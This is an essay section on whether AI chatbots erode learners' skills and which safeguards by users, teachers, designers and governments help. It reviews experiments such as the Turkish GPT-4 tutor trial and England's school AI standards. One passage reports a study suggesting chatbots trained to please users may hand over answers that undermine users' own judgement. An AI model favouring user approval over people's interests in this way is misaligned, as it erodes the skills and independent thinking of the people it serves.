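If the residents who read AI summaries did worse on that test, the town would have to decide who should change what. Residents could use the summaries differently, teachers could train pupils to argue without them, companies could redesign their products, and governments could set rules. The evidence is much better for some of these safeguards than for others.

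### What users can do for themselves

Chatbot users often hear that they should try a problem before asking, ask for hints instead of answers, and sometimes practise without AI. This advice is plausible, but researchers have tested only some of it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool. Four tested something a user could do alone. The table gives their results in standard deviations on a later test.

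| Advice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Take notes while working with the AI | Scores rose by 0.13 to 0.14 | Tested |
| Follow a set sequence of prompts | Scores rose by 0.78 | Tested |
| Follow written guidance on using AI well | Scores rose by 0.22 in one experiment. In another, learners pasted in fewer questions but did no better in the exam | Tested, with mixed results |
| Ask for hints instead of answers | People who chose to ask for hints did better, as in Liu's experiment, but they may have been more able | Plausible |
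| Try before asking | None of the four experiments tested this separately | Plausible |
| Practise regularly without AI | Cash and colleagues list refresher training as an open question | Plausible |

The gain of 0.78 is probably too large to expect elsewhere. Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 education trials in which the median effect was 0.10. They also describe a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which AI users' exam losses were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as pupils without AI got the same scores as those pupils. The pupils chose how fast to work, so the study can't show that slowing down helps. Still, a sudden drop in study time is a warning sign anyone can notice.

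The Measure C voter could therefore take notes on the chatbot's summary in her own words. She could also decide one ballot question in each election without AI. That would take her little effort, but nobody knows whether it is often enough to keep a skill.

These habits fail when people don't think they need them. Contractor and Reyes asked students who had worked without AI how much AI would have raised their scores. On average they guessed about 25 percentage points, at least five times the real gain.

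### What teachers can do

Teachers can check for lost skill with supervised exams. Medina's *Protecting Student Cognition in the Age of AI* describes a Brown University economics course whose students averaged nearly 96% on a take-home midterm, far above the course's usual results. Their professor, Roberto Serrano, suspected they had used AI and held the final exam in person, and the average fell below 49%. The gap shows that the take-home marks were a poor guide to what students could do alone. It doesn't measure how much skill they lost by using AI, because the two exams probably covered different material and students at home can consult their notes.

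*Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* suggests that courses that mainly test factual recall should perhaps return to in-person exams. Where that is impossible, it advises teachers to set tasks assuming students will use AI. An oral exam can test both argument and recall, but examining a class of 30 for ten minutes each takes five hours.

A supervised exam may give pupils a reason to practise, and a teacher can provide the practice itself by keeping the early stages of learning free of AI, for example by having pupils plan and draft their first essays by hand in class. The case for this rests partly on the setback among nine-year-olds in the calculator studies. The idea is plausible for essays, but those studies can't show how many essays a pupil should write before using a chatbot.

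An AI-free stage is hard to enforce at home, and in class it takes time that could go to discussion. It can also exclude pupils with disabilities if the teacher bans every kind of help. Medina, who has taught English and special education in New York for 13 years, tries to remove barriers while still requiring pupils to think. For example, a teacher could let software read a story aloud to a dyslexic pupil but still have him work out what the ending means.

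### What designers can do: the Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the high school experiment that Cash and colleagues cite. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

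The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups for practice. One group had only their textbook and notes, and a second also had an ordinary GPT-4 chat window. The third had a GPT-4 tutor whose hidden instructions included the correct solution and common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer. For the two AI groups, the figures in the table are the average for pupils without AI plus the estimated effect.

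| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4 chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Bastani and colleagues report that the ordinary chat reduced exam scores by 17%. That is 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations, similar to the effect in the largest of Liu's experiments. Pupils with the tutor did about as well in the exam as those without AI. The tutor's safeguard therefore largely prevented the loss, but although the tutor more than doubled practice scores, it produced no gain in learning.

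The tutor had the right answers and instructions to withhold them, while the ordinary chat had neither. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines whether the chat's mistakes or pupils' copying harmed their learning. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the ordinary chat answered that question correctly only 51% of the time. But pupils did not do measurably worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where the chat's reasoning was most often faulty. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils suffered mainly because they used the chat as a crutch.

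Pupils with the ordinary chat did not realise they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Both versions narrowed the differences between pupils' scores during practice, but not in the exam. The supervised exam counted towards final grades, but that did not stop pupils from copying during practice. The practice problems counted too, which rewarded copying. A teacher who wants honest practice might therefore give homework few marks or none.

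The experiment measured learning only on the same day and used a model from 2023. A current chatbot would get almost all of these problems right, so pupils would see few wrong answers but have more reason to copy. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4. Both versions are now old, so this is only mild evidence that a newer model would have the same effect.

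### Newer AI tutors

Later trials have been more favourable. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.08 to 0.29. But many of the experiments tested specially designed tutors, and they did not all use the same comparison.

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) compared an AI tutor with classes in which students solved problems together and the lecturer gave feedback, in a Harvard physics course with 194 students. Students learned more with the tutor, which is impressive because the classes were already a good way to teach. According to KQED, the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and Gregory Kestin, who taught the course, gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class. But the experiment covered only two lessons and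 had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much encouraging students to try first contributed.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) compared human tutors with an AI tutor in a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Pupils with AI support solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, against 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. Google makes the model, and the researchers call the trial exploratory.

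A larger trial, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), gave an AI platform called Medly to some pupils revising for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at about 16. Those given Medly averaged 13.95 marks on a later test, compared with 11.39 for pupils who revised as usual, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. But 31% of the pupils never took that test, and more of those without Medly dropped out. If the dropouts differed in ability between the groups, the true effect could be larger or smaller.

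*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of safeguard, the choice of the next problem. In a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools, every pupil had a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a real effort. When one pupil said he had no idea, got a hint and then demanded the answer, the chatbot asked again what he had tried. Half the pupils also had software that adjusted the difficulty of each problem to their progress, while the others worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. The adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI. Because both groups had the chatbot, the result supports adapting problems to pupils' progress but can't show whether the chatbot helped.

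Only two of the six experiments that Contractor and Reyes found test whether a tutor that guides pupils beats an ordinary chatbot, which is what a designer most needs to know. In Bastani's, the tutor's pupils scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in the exam. In the other, pupils gained no more knowledge from the tutor than from ChatGPT.

### Study modes and the pull of instant answers

The big chatbots now have modes that work like these tutors. According to Glasp's *AI study modes compared* (2026), Claude's Learning Mode launched in April 2025, ChatGPT's study mode in July and Gemini's Guided Learning in August. OpenAI worked with teachers and other specialists to write the hidden instructions behind study mode. These tell the chatbot to guide students in steps and check their understanding. But in *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, Furze (2025) asked it to explain a literary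 term, and it sent several questions and a quiz without waiting for a reply.

OpenAI has tested study mode on more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. The company's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students using study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used Google Search and YouTube without AI summaries. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, which students already have, so the trial can't show whether study mode teaches better.

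Study mode is also optional. Furze points out that nothing stops a bored or frustrated student from switching back to standard ChatGPT, and OpenAI's team accepts that this version tends to act as an "answer machine", according to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026). OpenAI said in *Introducing study mode* that it planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models, which would reach people who never turn the mode on. But a company that makes its chatbot slower to give answers risks losing customers to a rival. In Sharma's study, users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked undermining their judgement, so a company that trains its models to please users may be training them to hand over answers.

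Developers' written rules deal with this only in part. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which Anthropic uses to shape its models' behaviour, calls for help that reflects care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and doesn't merely please them. It also calls for Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. This is close to Frankfurt's and Dworkin's view of autonomy and has the same difficulty. Claude can't easily tell whether the Measure C voter would endorse having her letter written for her, and O'Rourke's experience suggests she might approve now and regret it later.

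OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that people need to know how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Under the Spec, a model should not steer users towards its own agenda. This protects independent thinking from manipulation, but a voter who asks a chatbot to write a whole letter still gets no practice, even though the chatbot hasn't steered them. Written rules are also only statements of intent, and Askell and colleagues admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match theirs.

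Chalkidis and Søgaard searched leading developers' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 and found that deskilling received little attention. They found no papers on it in a keyword search of the main AI conferences. They suggest that deskilling is harder to spot than violent or illegal content, which shows up in a single answer, and that companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. They therefore call for regulation and public information campaigns.

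### What governments can do

England has gone some way towards regulation with *Generative AI*, the Department for Education's product safety standards for AI in schools and colleges, updated in January 2026. The department expects products for learners not to give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints, ask pupils for a first step and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching to a mode that gives fuller answers should take some extra effort or need a teacher's approval. Products should also show teachers how often pupils ask the AI to do the work, for instance by pasting text into an answer box.

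These rules resemble the design of Bastani's tutor, so there is some evidence that they can prevent harm, but less that they improve learning. The restriction on complete worked examples may go too far, since people in Lira's experiments learned to write better letters by looking at a good one. The standards also depend on software recognising a "genuine" attempt, and a pupil can type nonsense to get past it. Their biggest limitation is that they apply to products for schools, and a pupil can use an ordinary chatbot on her phone at home.

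Estonia has chosen to bring AI into schools and study the results. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford University to follow nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. They are testing measures that cover persistence and motivation as well as exam scores. Jaan Aru, a computer scientist at Tartu, says the big question is how to measure AI's long-term impact on learning.

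The study is large enough to detect small effects, if some comparable students go without the AI. It could still fail as a safeguard, because OpenAI supplies the product and is also helping to decide what counts as success. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is openly suspicious of a company that invents a new measure after mixed results on an old one. That suspicion is a little unfair, since exam scores can miss a loss of persistence. But the ministry could settle the doubt by also setting an exam that students take without AI and that OpenAI has no part in designing.

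### When friction does harm

Furze's example of the bored student applies to schools as well as companies. If the approved tutor withholds an answer that another chatbot gives at once, pupils may switch to the chatbot without safeguards. A school can reduce this risk by having pupils practise in class and by giving no marks for answers they could copy. A town library can do little to stop adults from switching, so its safeguards must be useful enough that they want to keep them.

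Friction may also do the most harm to the people who most need help. A rule against full solutions might have denied Hannah Alice Simon, the blind student, the solutions that helped her through her mathematics courses. But *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that an AI mentor that refused to do students' work, and instead helped them plan and reflect, could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning. The mentor also had clear rules for bringing in a human. A pupil alone at home with a tutor that only asks questions may give up, so a school that withholds answers should make sure someone is available to explain them.

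The remaining objection is that safeguards are paternalistic. This applies mainly to adults, who should be able to turn any safeguard off, as users of study mode can. Some pupils want restrictions. Connected by Data's *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) reports that pupils raised the idea of a "schools mode", which England's standards now reflect.

### A procedure for judging a case

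Suppose a teacher in the Measure C town wants her class of sixteen-year-olds to write to the newspaper about the measure, and some ask to use a chatbot. She can use the following steps, and so can a parent, official or designer with a different case.

1. List what the person would hand over. The pupils might hand over the facts about the water mains, the reasons, the choice of side or the wording.
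2. Find the closest earlier tool, and ask whether people kept practising the skill while they used it. A spelling checker is a fair precedent for help with wording, but not for a chatbot that supplies the reasons.
3. Ask whether the person still governs their own judgement. Each pupil should be able to explain the letter's reasons, and say what the chatbot might have left out.
4. Ask what self-government needs from this person. These pupils can vote in two years, and will have to answer neighbours who disagree with them.
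5. Decide whether the skill is a core one, and who must keep it. If nobody needs it, allow the use and stop here. If only some people need it, make sure they practise. Every pupil needs to learn to build an argument, but the teacher can leave the letter's layout to software.
6. Test for loss without AI. A few weeks after the lessons, the teacher can compare each pupil's unaided arguments on a topic prepared with the chatbot and one prepared without it. She should mark the reasoning, the reply to objections and the use of sources separately.
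7. Weigh any loss against the gains, for the public as well as the pupils. It counts in the chatbot's favour if a shy pupil writes to the newspaper for the first time, and against it if thirty letters make the same three points.
8. Choose the lightest safeguard that fits the problem, and decide who can apply it. Pupils who can build an argument might only need to write down their reasons first, and if they skip that at home, the teacher can move the first draft into class. The others need lessons without AI.
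9. Set a date to repeat the unaided test. If the pupils can now argue as well alone as they could before, the teacher can relax the safeguard and test again later. If they can't, she should try a different one.
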